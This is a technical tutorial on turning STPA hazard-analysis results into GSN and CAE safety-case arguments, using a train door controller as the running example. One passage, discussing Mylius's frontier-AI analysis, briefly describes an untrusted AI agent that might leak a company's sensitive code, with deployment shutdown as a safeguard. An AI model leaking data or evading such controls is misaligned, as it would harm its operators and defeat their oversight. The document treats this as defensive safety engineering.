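# Building safety cases from STPA results with Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence

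## What STPA produces and what a safety case needs

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the study of how a system could cause harm. It produces four linked lists: outcomes to avoid, system states that lead to them, commands that cause those states, and reasons such commands might occur. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In many industries, writing, reviewing and accepting such a case is a central part of safety assurance. The two main notations for drawing the argument are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

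STPA is based on STAMP, a model of how accidents happen that Nancy Leveson of MIT set out in a 2012 book. The standard introduction to STPA is Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018). Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the early 1990s. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed CAE and describes it briefly in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*.

A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body for safety engineers, maintains the rules of GSN. The current edition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which followed editions in 2011 and 2018. STPA had no cross-industry standard until 25 March 2025, when the engineering standards body SAE International issued J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). The 42-page standard covers terminology, steps and expected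 deliverables, and SAE lists no revision since. According to a talk at the MIT STAMP Workshop, *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), J3307 specifies what an analysis requires, while a companion document, J3187, covers how to do it.

### The four steps, applied to a train door

In most older hazard analyses, engineers start from a failure, such as a stuck valve or a failed sensor, and trace its consequences. Leveson and Thomas argue that this misses accidents in which every part did what its designers specified. They cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal for those sensors, but the software requirements omitted it, so the software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look at who or what gives commands, on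 what information, and when a command would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, often involving software. However, Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for details of the comparisons.

An automatic controller that opens and closes the doors of a passenger train is small enough to show the steps clearly. Thomas (2012) analysed it in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani later used it in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments* to connect STPA with a safety case.

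**Step 1 is to define the purpose of the analysis.** The analysts and the system's stakeholders first agree on the losses, the outcomes they find unacceptable. Some older papers call these accidents. A loss can be death, injury, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data. The analysts then name the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. The train door has three losses and three hazards.

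| Loss | Hazard that leads to it |
|---|---|
| L1: A passenger falls out of the train | H2: The door opens while the train is moving or not in a station |
| L2: A closing door hits a passenger | H1: The door closes on a person in the doorway |
| L3: A passenger is trapped inside during an emergency | H3: Passengers cannot get out during an emergency |

A hazard must be a state that the designers can control and always want to prevent. "The door is open" is not a hazard, because a train's doors must sometimes open. "A sensor has failed" is not one either, because it describes a possible cause, and STPA identifies causes in a later step. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and rewriting each as a constraint, such as "The door must not open while the train is moving."

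Every later step of STPA depends on the choice of losses. In Thomas's analysis, doors that stay shut at a routine stop are not hazardous, because missing a station is not one of the three losses and does not lead to any of them. The same behaviour would be a hazard if the stakeholders counted inconvenience as a loss.

**Step 2, modeling the control structure,** produces a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. The door has a single loop, in which a door controller sends commands to an actuator, the actuator moves the door, and sensors report back to the controller. Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* lists four commands (open, stop opening, close, stop closing) and two kinds of feedback (the door's position and whether something obstructs it). The controller also receives three inputs from outside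 the loop (the train's motion, the train's position relative to the platform, and an emergency signal).

The controller has a process model that represents the state of the door and the train. The model has five variables, one for each of those signals. Door position can be fully open, fully closed, partly open or unknown, and each of the other four variables has two definite values and "unknown". Even a door controller therefore has 324 possible combinations. Many of the problems STPA identifies arise when a controller's process model doesn't match the actual state of the system.

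The diagram shows functions, so it need not match the wiring. An arrow labelled "open" means only that the design provides a way to send the command, not that the door will open.

In step 3 of STPA, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions (UCAs). A control action is a command from a controller to the thing it controls, and it is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in some context. The analyst checks each command for four ways it could lead to a hazard. Thomas's door analysis has examples of all four.

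| How the command is unsafe | Train door example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller gives no open command when the door has closed on a person | H1 |
| Given | The controller gives the open command while the train is moving | H2 |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The controller gives the close command before passengers have finished getting on or off | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The controller ends the open command too soon during an emergency stop | H3 |

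The commands in the list are dangerous only in certain contexts; if one were always dangerous, the engineers would leave it out of the design. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but an analyst may still miss contexts that belong in them. Each UCA, like each hazard, can be rewritten as a constraint, this time on one controller: "The door controller must not give the open command while the train is moving."

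Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani count 13 UCAs for the door, plus three safe commands that become dangerous if the door does not carry them out.

In **step 4**, the analyst identifies loss scenarios. A loss scenario is a set of causes that leads to a UCA or directly to a hazard. The analyst first explains how each UCA could occur. For example, if the door is closing on a passenger and the obstruction sensor misses her, the process model shows a clear doorway and the controller sends no open command. The analyst also explains how a correct command could fail to take effect, for instance because the actuator jams. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing single causes such as "sensor failure", because such a list hides how causes combine.

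Newcomers most often get stuck on the last of STPA's four steps, building scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) keeps the same four steps but adds a more formal procedure for this one, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps in a set of scenarios.

STPA has no fifth step for mitigations. The engineers derive them from the scenarios, as design changes, requirements or procedures. For the door, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani write three requirements:

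- Req1: if a person is in the doorway and the door is partly open, the controller shall issue the open command.
- Req2: the probability of sensor failure shall be below 0.01 per year.
- Req3: the system shall monitor the sensor continuously for correct operation.

Each item in an STPA references the items above it, usually in square brackets. A reader can trace Req2 up to the unreliable sensor scenario, then to the missing open command, then to H1, and then to L2, in which the door hits a passenger.

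### What a safety case is made of

SCSC defines an assurance case as a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. A safety case is an assurance case in which the developer sets out to show that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The claim is only that the system is acceptably safe, because nobody can show that a train door will never hurt anyone. The context matters because a case for a door on a metro line does not automatically hold for the same door on a mountain railway.

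The argument supports a large claim with smaller claims, and those with still smaller ones, until each branch ends in something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report. Many engineers have written such arguments in prose, but when the prose is long, it is hard to see which evidence relates to which claim. A diagram makes a missing step easier to spot.

GSN has six core elements and a marker for unfinished branches. Several examples below adapt Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's door case, but the test report and company procedure are invented.

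| GSN element | Drawn as | What it holds | Train door example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence | "The design adequately mitigates hazard H1." |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how the goals below support the goal above | "Argument over each hazard that STPA identified" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Door reversal test report" |
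| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy | "List of losses and hazards" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "The control structure gives enough information to find the UCAs." |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for a goal or strategy | "The company's safety procedure permits argument by hazard." |
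| Undeveloped marker | Hollow diamond under a goal or strategy | A sign that the author has not developed this branch | Diamond under "The software meets Req1." |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements. A SupportedBy arrow has a solid head and points from a goal to the sub-goals (directly or through a strategy) or evidence that support it. An InContextOf arrow has a hollow head and attaches a context, assumption or justification to a goal or strategy. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself.

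Assumptions and justifications are both drawn as ovals, but they differ in scope. An assumption, like a context, applies to the whole branch beneath the element it is attached to, while a justification applies only to the element itself. An unsound assumption near the top of the diagram can therefore undermine everything below it. The standard's introductory example is the assumption that the engineers have identified all credible hazards.

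A minimal piece of GSN takes two lines:

```
Goal G1: The door reopens if it closes on a person.
  SupportedBy -> Solution Sn1: Door reversal test report
```

According to SCSC, drawing an argument in GSN shows what the author asserts and makes the argument easier to challenge, but does not make it true.

CAE has fewer parts. A claim is a statement that a reader can judge true or false; one of Adelard's examples is "All identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log". Evidence is a reference to a document or result that supports a claim. Between them can stand an argument, which describes the approach that connects the two, such as "argue by considering safety of subsystems". Adelard treats the argument node as optional where the step is obvious to its intended readers, although fuller versions of CAE attach a side-claim there to justify the step. Scope and definitions go into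 the text of the claim. The door fragment looks much the same:

```
Claim C1: The door reopens if it closes on a person.
  Argument A1: direct test of the door -> Evidence E1: Door reversal test report
```

### From what could go wrong to why it is dealt with

An STPA and a safety case for the same door share most of their vocabulary, but STPA items only describe what could go wrong. A safety case also needs claims that someone has dealt with it and reasons to believe those claims, so building one takes much more than redrawing the STPA results.

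One UCA from the door analysis is "The controller gives the open command while the train is moving." The corresponding constraint is "The controller must not give the open command while the train is moving." A safety case needs the claim "The controller does not give the open command while the train is moving." This claim is about the finished product and could be false, so it needs evidence, for example from tests of the circuit that blocks the command above a certain speed. An analyst can complete all four steps of STPA before any such circuit exists.

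For the same reason, nobody can judge how safe a system is from its list of UCAs alone. Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts keep a UCA on the list even when the design already has a safeguard against it. In their example, an aircraft's automatic brakes fail to engage on landing. The pilots have a separate manual brake, but the UCA stays on the list because STPA is a worst-case method and the manual brake might not work either. This is sensible for finding problems, but it means that a train with a thoroughly tested door interlock and a train with none could produce the same list of UCAs, so the safety case has to show how they differ.

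The lists sometimes also contain a conflict that listing can't settle. Thomas gives the example of an emergency on a moving train, where opening the doors could throw passengers onto the track and keeping them shut could trap people in a burning carriage. His analysis marks both as hazardous and adds a design decision to move the passengers to other carriages, stop the train, and then open the doors. To judge whether that is good enough, a reviewer will need information from outside the tables, such as how long the train takes to stop and whether passengers in a packed carriage can move at all.

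A reference in square brackets, such as "[H1]" after a UCA, records only that the command can lead to H1. Preventing every listed UCA may not be enough to prevent H1, because the list may be missing one. An argument that leads from losses down to mitigations needs to show, at every level, that preventing everything listed is enough to prevent the item above it. Compliance with J3307 does not show this. SAE International suggests that a company can use the standard to demonstrate that it has carried out an effective STPA. This is useful support for the quality of the analysis, but the safety case also needs evidence about the door itself.

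Leveson doubts the value of arguing for safety after the fact. In the handbook, she writes that engineers cannot assure safety into a system and have to design it in, and that when they find flaws late, they put their effort into looking for arguments that the flaws do not need fixing. This is a fair criticism of bad safety cases, but it applies less to a case that starts near the beginning of development and guides the work, as Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani recommend. Designers can then treat a claim without evidence as a task while they can still change the design. A team that starts its GSN argument a month before delivery is still open to Leveson's criticism.

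Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's door case shows where STPA's contribution to a safety case ends. Their argument goes from H1 through the missing open command and a faulty process model to Req1. For Req1 they add one more goal, that the engineers have correctly and completely implemented and verified the requirement. They mark this goal as undeveloped with a hollow diamond because, they explain, it is not part of STPA.

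## The argument that leads from losses to mitigations

A safety case built on STPA has the same argument structure in every notation. The system is safe if its design prevents every loss. The design prevents a loss if it prevents the hazards that lead to that loss, and it prevents a hazard if the related control actions are never unsafe. A control action is never unsafe if none of its UCAs occurs. A UCA does not occur if the design prevents the loss scenarios that lead to it, which requires the mitigations to be in place and to work.

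Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani make roughly this argument about the train door, and two later works adapt it. *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering* (Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak, 2024) applies it in GSN to a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) outlines it in CAE for the most advanced AI systems.

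### Turning dangers into claims

The writer first turns each STPA entry into a claim about the finished system that could be true or false.

| STPA item | Entry for the train door | Claim for the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | L2: A closing door hits a passenger | No closing door hits a passenger. |
| Hazard | H1: The door closes on a person in the doorway | The door never closes on a person in the doorway. |
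| Control action | Open | The controller never gives, withholds or mistimes the open command in a way that leads to H1. |
| UCA | The controller gives no open command when a person is in the doorway | Whenever a person is in the doorway, the controller gives the open command. |
| Loss scenario | The sensor misses a person, the process model shows a clear doorway, and the controller gives no open command | This combination of events never occurs. |
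| Mitigation | Req2: The probability of sensor failure shall be below 0.01 per year | The fitted sensor's probability of failure is below 0.01 per year. |

A quick test of a claim is to ask what observation would refute it. One passenger struck by a closing door refutes the claim for L2. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani word some lower goals differently, such as the goal that an unreliable sensor "is addressed". It is hard to think of any door behavior that would refute this goal, because an engineer who has only written a requirement about the sensor has, in a sense, addressed it.

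A loss scenario combines several causes, and breaking any link between them prevents the scenario. A second sensor of a different type would break the first link, and a controller that treats a stalled motor as a sign of an obstruction would break a later one. One good mitigation can therefore be enough for a scenario, whereas every claim higher up in the argument needs all of its sub-claims.

Whether the fitted sensor meets the figure in Req2 is a separate question from whether that figure is low enough. In a hypothetical fleet with 1,000 doors and one sensor per door, a failure probability just under 0.01 per year would mean about ten failed sensors a year. A reviewer could therefore accept the sensor's test results and still reject the claim about the scenario.

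### A completeness claim at every step

Each step of the argument has the same logical form:

```
sub-claim 1 AND ... AND sub-claim n AND completeness claim  =>  parent claim
```

The arrow means that if everything on the left is true, the parent claim must be true. Without the completeness claim, the sub-claims cover only the items somebody thought to list. The full argument has six such steps.

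| Parent claim | Sub-claims | Completeness claim |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe in its stated use. | The design prevents each listed loss. | The list contains every loss that the stakeholders would find unacceptable. |
| The design prevents a given loss. | The design prevents each hazard listed for that loss. | No other state of the system can lead to the loss. |
| The design prevents a given hazard. | No related control action is ever unsafe. | Nothing else can lead to the hazard. |
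| A given control action is never unsafe. | None of its listed UCAs occurs. | The list contains every context in which the control action, or its absence, leads to a hazard. |
| A given UCA never occurs. | The design prevents each listed loss scenario. | No other combination of causes can produce the UCA. |
| The design prevents a given loss scenario. | The listed mitigations are in place and work as specified. | Mitigations that work as specified are enough to break the scenario. |

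Suppose the door closes on a passenger's coat after she has stepped onto the platform, and the departing train drags her along. This loss is missing from the list, which covers only falling out of the train, being hit by the door, and being trapped inside during an emergency. Every claim below the top could therefore be true and well tested while the claim that the door is safe is false, and more tests of the listed items would not fix this.

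A missing scenario near the bottom also undermines the top claim. If the analysts overlook one way the controller can fail to send the open command, they have not shown that the UCA never occurs, and so have not shown that the design prevents H1 or L2, or that the door is safe. The door may still be safe, because the overlooked scenario may never happen, but the argument no longer gives a reason to think so.

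The last completeness claim in the table is easy to leave out. Ahlbrecht and colleagues consider a branch complete once engineers have implemented and verified the mitigation, and Mylius ends with evidence that mitigations are in place or that the system meets its safety requirements. A team can meet both criteria even if the requirement is wrong.

Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani attach assumptions to their steps, but some of these leave gaps in the argument. One is that mitigating the hazards identified by STPA deals with the accidents caused by those hazards. This is close to true by definition, and it leaves out accidents caused by any other hazard. Another is that identifying and elaborating the scenarios mitigates the UCA. This cannot be right as worded, because describing a scenario, such as a sensor fault, does not prevent it. Ahlbrecht and colleagues' assumptions are more useful. For example,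 they assume that the analysts have identified all relevant losses and all UCAs, and they give an activity to justify each assumption, such as a peer review.

Rushby (2015) argues in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that assumptions are logically much like other sub-claims, because the parent claim depends on both being true. A completeness claim therefore needs just as much support even if the diagram shows it as an assumption.

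How strictly to read the arrow is disputed. In a deductive step, the sub-claims guarantee the parent claim, while in an inductive step they only make it more credible. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, recommends that all reasoning steps should eventually be deductive. Until a step is deductive, the writer can add a side-claim that something is missing and leave it without evidence as a reminder of the gap. Even if every step is deductive, the whole case is not a proof, because people still have to judge the evidence. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes arguments in this style as mostly deductive, with defeaters to record the remaining doubts.

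Support between claims can also be treated as a matter of degree. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) attaches two judgements to each supporting link, namely how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true and how credible it is if the premise is false. The paper uses a special calculus of opinions, but ordinary probabilities show the idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer is 95% confident that the design prevents every hazard listed for L2. If it does, she is 90% confident that it prevents L2, and if it does not, she is 30% confident. Her overall confidence that the design prevents L2 is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87.

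The 90% figure reflects most of the doubt about unlisted hazards, and it is hard to say how a reviewer would arrive at it. The deductive form is a better starting point for a case built from STPA, because the writer has to state what the hazard list would need to contain. The team can then grade its confidence in that claim.

### Prevented, mitigated, or free from unacceptable risk

Claiming that the hazards are "prevented" makes the reasoning easiest. If none of the listed hazards ever occurs, no combination of them occurs either, so whether they are independent doesn't matter. But it is hard to find evidence that a hazard never occurs, especially where the design relies on a sensor.

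"Mitigated" usually means made less likely or less harmful, so a claim that a hazard is mitigated needs a threshold. Rushby examines an example from the GSN standard in which engineers have eliminated one hazard, kept a second below one in a million per year and a third below one in a thousand. He objects that inferring from these figures that the system is safe treats the hazards as independent and ignores combinations of them.

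Even without special combinations of scenarios, a probability threshold that is reasonable for each scenario may be too high for the system. Suppose there are 60 scenarios, each with a probability below one in a thousand per year. The probability that at least one occurs could still be close to 6% per year.

Mitigation also includes protection after a hazard has occurred. Leveson and Thomas note that a constraint can specify what the system must do then. If two aircraft come too close, something must detect this and keep them from colliding. Preventing the hazard is enough to prevent the loss, but it is not the only way. On the train, a soft rubber edge could protect a passenger's wrist from injury after H1 has occurred. To claim this protection in the argument, the team would need a separate branch for what happens after H1 and would have to reword L2 from "hits" to "injures".

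"Free from unacceptable risk" describes the risk that remains once all the mitigations are in place. It requires deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to combine the risks of the separate branches. In the door case, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani move from causes that are "addressed" to hazards that are "mitigated" and then to a controller "free from unacceptable risks leading to identified accidents". Each change of wording is a step that needs its own support. A simpler approach is to use "prevented" where the evidence allows it, state a numerical limit where it does not, and add up the limits near the top of the argument.

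Because that top claim covers only "identified" accidents, it does not need the first completeness claim. The woman dragged by her coat does not count against it, because nobody identified that accident. A shorter list of accidents also makes the claim easier to support, and a team that identified none could make it without any evidence.

Limiting a claim to identified hazards is acceptable if the safety case addresses elsewhere whether all hazards have been identified. In the GSN standard's example, the goal covers only "all identified hazards", but an accompanying assumption states that all hazards have been identified. Together they amount to a claim about all hazards. The wording becomes a problem when a manager or regulator reads only the top claim and takes "free from identified risks" to mean "safe".

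### When the right command has no effect

The chain from hazard to control action to UCA covers only hazards that begin with a wrong command or a missing one. But in step 4, analysts also look for loss scenarios in which the controller does nothing wrong but the system carries out its command badly or not at all.

In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's automatic brake controller correctly sends the brake command on landing. The aircraft may still not slow down because an actuator has failed, the wiring is wrong or the hydraulic pressure is too low. Even if the brakes work, the wheels may slide on a wet runway. A faulty valve can also apply the brakes during takeoff when the controller has sent no command. Similarly, a door's motor can jam after a correct open command, or a broken latch can let the door slide open between stations.

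Thomas keeps the distinction in his newer procedure for building scenarios. It has four classes of scenario, and only two of them explain UCAs.

Ahlbrecht and colleagues put every loss scenario under a UCA, so their argument has no natural place for a jammed motor. Mylius's outline for a safety case has the same gap. His glossary defines a loss scenario only as a set of causes that can lead to a UCA, although his main text also mentions commands that are not carried out properly.

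One entry in his analysis shows how analysts can work around the gap. A software layer orders an AI agent's memory to be reset between tasks, but a bug lets some of it survive. Mylius lists this as a UCA under the heading for commands not provided, even though the layer did send the command. The entry keeps the danger in the case but misplaces the fault. An engineer who followed the heading would check whether the layer sends its resets and find that it does.

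It is safer to give each hazard two branches:

```
No related control action is ever unsafe
AND the process carries out every safe command properly
    and does nothing hazardous without a command
AND completeness claim
=>  the design prevents the hazard
```

This top-level split needs no list, because when a hazard occurs, the commands were either unsafe or safe. One level down, the branch for safe commands needs its own lists of loss scenarios and mitigations, with claims that they are complete. The door analysis already contains three commands that belong in this branch, because they are safe but become dangerous if the door does not carry them out.

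### Control actions as safeguards and as dangers

Published versions of the argument also differ on the role of control actions. Mylius treats them as safeguards, with specific control actions preventing each hazard, whereas Ahlbrecht and colleagues see a control action as a possible source of danger. Their case must therefore show that the control action is never unsafe. In their collision warning system, for example, an inadequate warning to the pilot could cause a hazard.

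If control actions are safeguards, a reviewer should ask whether they are strong enough and whether any are missing. If they are dangers, she should ask whether the analysts have examined every command that could do harm.

Neither reading fits every command. In Mylius's example, an AI company runs an untrusted agent and wants to keep it from leaking sensitive code. Shutting down the deployment is a safeguard. The agent's request for data from the company's files is also listed as a control action, but it does not prevent a leak. The train door's open command is a safeguard against H1 and H3 but can lead to H2.

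The safeguard reading also causes a problem at the next step. Mylius follows the claim that control actions prevent the hazard with an argument that each control action could be unsafe in certain ways, which is a reason to doubt the claim. To support the claim, the writer has to show that none of these unsafe control actions occurs.

Rushby found a similar ambiguity in the GSN standard's example, where a claim about how the engineers developed the software is separate from the claims about hazards. He could not tell whether the software was meant to control hazards or was itself a source of them, and he noted that these two cases would need different arguments. He rebuilt the safety case on the assumption that the software was meant to control hazards.

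For STPA, "this control action is never unsafe" is the better wording because it covers both readings. Withholding a needed command is one of the four unsafe forms, so a safeguard that fails to act counts as unsafe. But this works only for commands in the control structure. If the designers never gave the train a way to hold the doors shut, there is no command to analyze. Part of the completeness claim for each hazard should therefore be that the control structure contains every command needed to prevent it.

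Ahlbrecht and colleagues added a separate level for control actions to the earlier pattern by Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, partly because it makes a forgotten command easy to spot.

### Mitigations that create new hazards

Req1 for the train door has a flaw that the argument so far would not reveal. It requires the controller to issue the open command whenever a person is in the doorway and the door is partly open, whether or not the train is moving. If a passenger is leaning against a partly open door while the train is at full speed, a controller that follows Req1 will open the door and she may fall out, so the mitigation for H1 causes H2.

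The condition is first omitted in the UCA, whose context mentions only the person in the doorway. The claim formed by inverting the UCA omits it too, and so does the requirement. Even perfect verification of Req1 would show only that the door reliably does the wrong thing in this case.

Leveson and Thomas describe a real protection that failed in this way. Aircraft software stopped pilots from activating the thrust reversers in the air, where this would be dangerous. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid instead of spinning normally, so the software did not detect that the aircraft had landed. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

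Repairs that look obvious carry the same risk. For the Mars Polar Lander, Thomas suggests that the software prevent the engines from shutting off without an active landing signal. This would have blocked the early shutdown, but the engines also have to stop as soon as the lander touches down to avoid damage. If the landing signal never arrived, the new rule would keep them running on the ground.

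Mitigations can also change the control structure. Thomas lists adding or removing controllers, control actions and feedback among the possible solutions, and each new control action can introduce new UCAs. The completeness claims from the first analysis then apply only to the old design. Mylius recommends repeating STPA after developing mitigations. The analysis at the top of the safety case therefore has to cover a design that includes the mitigations at the bottom. The team can stop when a new round leads to no further changes, though this may not happen quickly.

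### How large the case becomes

The number of claims grows fast even for a small system. For example, a hypothetical system might have two losses, two hazards and five control actions. If each control action has three unsafe forms, and each unsafe form has four loss scenarios, the safety case contains 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 claims about scenarios.

Now suppose each control action can contribute to both hazards, and each hazard to both losses. In a pure tree, where every claim has one parent, the writer has to repeat the material for each control action under both hazards and the material for each hazard under both losses, so every scenario appears four times.

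| Claims about | With shared claims | In a pure tree |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 2 | 2 |
| Hazards | 2 | 4 |
| Control actions | 5 | 20 |
| UCAs | 15 | 60 |
| Loss scenarios | 60 | 240 |

The tree contains no more information than the shared version and is harder to maintain, because an engineer who corrects one copy of a scenario can miss the other three. Rushby points out that an argument does not have to be a tree, since one sub-claim can support several claims above it. Ahlbrecht and colleagues' procedure for generating a case automatically links to an element that already exists instead of copying it.

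A claim can soundly support several parent claims only if it means the same thing under each. "This scenario never occurs" does, but "this scenario is sufficiently unlikely" may not, because a failure rate that is tolerable when the failure delays passengers at a station may be far too high when it traps them in a fire.

The 60 scenarios also leave out cases in which the right command has no effect. Including four of these for each control action would add 20 scenarios.

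Completeness claims add still more claims, because every claim that the writer splits needs one. Even without those extra scenarios, the shared version needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 5 + 15 + 60 = 85 completeness claims. If each were 99% likely to be true and they were independent, the chance that all 85 were true would be about 43%. Real completeness claims are not independent, since the same analysts work from the same control structure, and one mistake in that structure could make many of them false at once.

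## Writing the case in Goal Structuring Notation

To draw the argument from losses to mitigations in GSN, the writer maps each STPA result to an element of the diagram. Lists go into contexts because they define what the argument covers. Each danger on a list becomes a goal, and the step from one level to the next becomes a strategy. Each requirement becomes a goal with a solution beneath it. The numbers in the table come from Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's train door case.

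| STPA output | GSN elements | Train door case |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | One context for the lists, one goal per hazard | C1; G3, G4, G5 |
| Control structure | One context | C2 |
| UCAs | One context for the list, one goal per UCA | C3; G12, G13, G14 and others |
| Loss scenarios | One context for each UCA's list, one goal per scenario | C5; G16, G17 |
| Requirements | One context for the list, one goal per requirement | C7; G20 |
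| None (the evidence comes from outside STPA) | Solutions | None |

Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani based the goals on the UCAs because analysts need the UCAs anyway to find loss scenarios, but a writer could base them on the constraints instead.

SCSC recommends a six-step loop for building a GSN argument from the top down, which Tim Kelly devised in his doctoral thesis at York. For a case based on STPA, the loop looks like this:

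1. Write a goal as a full sentence with a single claim. The first one is the top claim about the door.
2. Attach contexts that define anything a reader could misunderstand, such as which door design and which trains the claim covers.
3. Choose a strategy. With STPA it is nearly always "Argument over each item in the list of hazards", or of UCAs, or of scenarios.
4. Attach that list to the strategy as a context, along with any assumption the step relies on.
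5. Write one goal for each item on the list, and one more for the claim that the list is complete. Then take each new goal back to step 2.
6. When a goal is narrow enough for a document to settle it, attach the document as a solution.

The completeness goal in step 5 is an addition to Kelly's method. The rest of steps 3 to 5 is close to clerical work once the STPA is finished.

SCSC also describes how to work upwards from existing evidence, which suits a team with an old train and many existing test reports. The team can then use the STPA lists to find goals that have no report. But a case written this late can easily become a record of what the team has already decided. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that engineers sometimes use GSN this way.

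### The train door branch as published

Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani spread their branch over several diagrams. In outline, with the wording shortened, it runs as follows:

```
G1  The controller is free from unacceptable risks leading to identified accidents
  S1  [context C1: accidents and hazards] [assumption A1]
  G3  H1 (door closes on a person in the doorway) is mitigated
    S2  [context C2: control structure] [assumption A2]
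    S3  [context C3: UCAs]
    G12  UCA1 (no open command when someone is in the doorway) is mitigated
      S5  [context C5: scenarios and causal factors] [assumption A5]
      G16  CF1 (wrong process model) is addressed
        S6  [context C7: requirements] [assumption A6]
        G20  Req1 is correctly and completely implemented and verified
             (undeveloped)
      G17  CF2 (unreliable sensor) is addressed
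```

The top goal, G1, has three sub-goals, one for each hazard, and the paper develops only the one for H1. Two strategies connect H1 to the UCAs. S2 is an argument over the control structure, and S3 is an argument over the list of UCAs. SCSC permits an arrow from a strategy to a goal but not from one strategy to another, so in a new case it is simplest to merge S2 and S3 and attach both contexts to the merged strategy.

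The three UCAs written out in the paper all concern H1, but their goals support G3, G4 and G5 together through S3. In GSN, the sub-goals under a parent jointly support it. On a literal reading, UCAs about doors closing on passengers are therefore part of the support for the claim about doors opening on a moving train. Only the hazard labels inside the boxes show which hazard each UCA concerns. A separate strategy for each hazard would remove the confusion.

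Two causal factors appear below UCA1. In CF1, the process model does not account for the need to open the door when someone is in the doorway. The controller could receive correct information that a passenger is there and still not be programmed to react, so CF1 is arguably a missing rule in the control software rather than a process model flaw. This distinction affects what evidence the team needs. In CF2, the sensor does not detect the person. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani respond to CF1 with Req1, the rule about when to open, and to CF2 with Req2 and Req3, which limit the sensor's failure probability and require continuous monitoring. They do not draw the branch for Req2 and Req3.

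UCA1 is one of the door's 13 UCAs, and the whole analysis led to dozens of scenarios and, in the paper's words, "dozens of GSNs". Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute this to the complexity of the system and expect the same from any pattern.

Part of the burden is repetition, though, which GSN can reduce. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's generic pattern shows a single hazard goal with a mark meaning "repeat this for each of the *m* hazards". SCSC's current edition also allows a template argument, in which the team draws a repeated branch once, with blanks, and adds a table of entries to fill them. For the door, one diagram and a table with 13 rows could replace many near-identical pages. The table has to fill every blank, and the template cannot contain undeveloped goals, so the published branch would not yet qualify. Branches must also have the same shape to share a template. A missing software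 rule and an unreliable sensor call for different kinds of evidence, so they would probably need separate templates.

Copying branches by hand also introduces mistakes. GSN requires every element in a module to have a unique identifier, but *LLMs as Judges* (2025) found duplicates in two published cases, one on safety and one on security. If two goals are both called G16, a reviewer's comment on G16 could refer to either.

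### Finishing the branch

The published branch stops at G20, where it would have to start citing evidence. The continuation below is illustrative, and its figures, documents and new requirements are all invented.

Req1 needs correcting first because, as written, it would also open the door of a moving train. Under the corrected version, Req1a, the controller shall issue the open command if a person is in the doorway, the door is partly open and the train is stationary. Another branch then has to show that the train cannot move until its doors are locked. G20 also needs splitting because "correctly and completely implemented and verified" contains several claims, and SCSC's rule is one claim per goal.

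```
G12  While the train is stationary, the controller gives the open command
     whenever a person is in the doorway of a partly open door.
  S5   Argument over each loss scenario listed for UCA1  [context C5]
  G16  No missing rule in the control software causes UCA1.
    G20  The software on the train meets Req1a.
      G21  The tested software gives the open command in all 9 states
           that Req1a covers.
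        Sn1  Simulator test report, section 4
      G22  The train runs the same software version as the simulator.
        Sn2  Release record for the door software
  G17  An undetected sensor fault occurs with a probability below 0.001
       per door per year.
    G23  The sensor's probability of failure is below 0.01 per year.  (Req2)
      Sn3  Sensor reliability report, section 2
    G24  The monitor misses at most 1 in 10 sensor faults.  (Req3)
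      Sn4  Fault injection report
  G18  When the monitor reports a fault, the controller treats the
       doorway as occupied.  (Req4, new)
    Sn5  Simulator test report, section 6
  G19  List C5 contains every way in which UCA1 can occur.
       (undeveloped)
```

The nine states in G21 come from the controller's process model. Req1a fixes the door position, the obstruction and the train's motion. That leaves the train's position at the platform and the emergency signal, each with three possible values, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, all of which the team can test.

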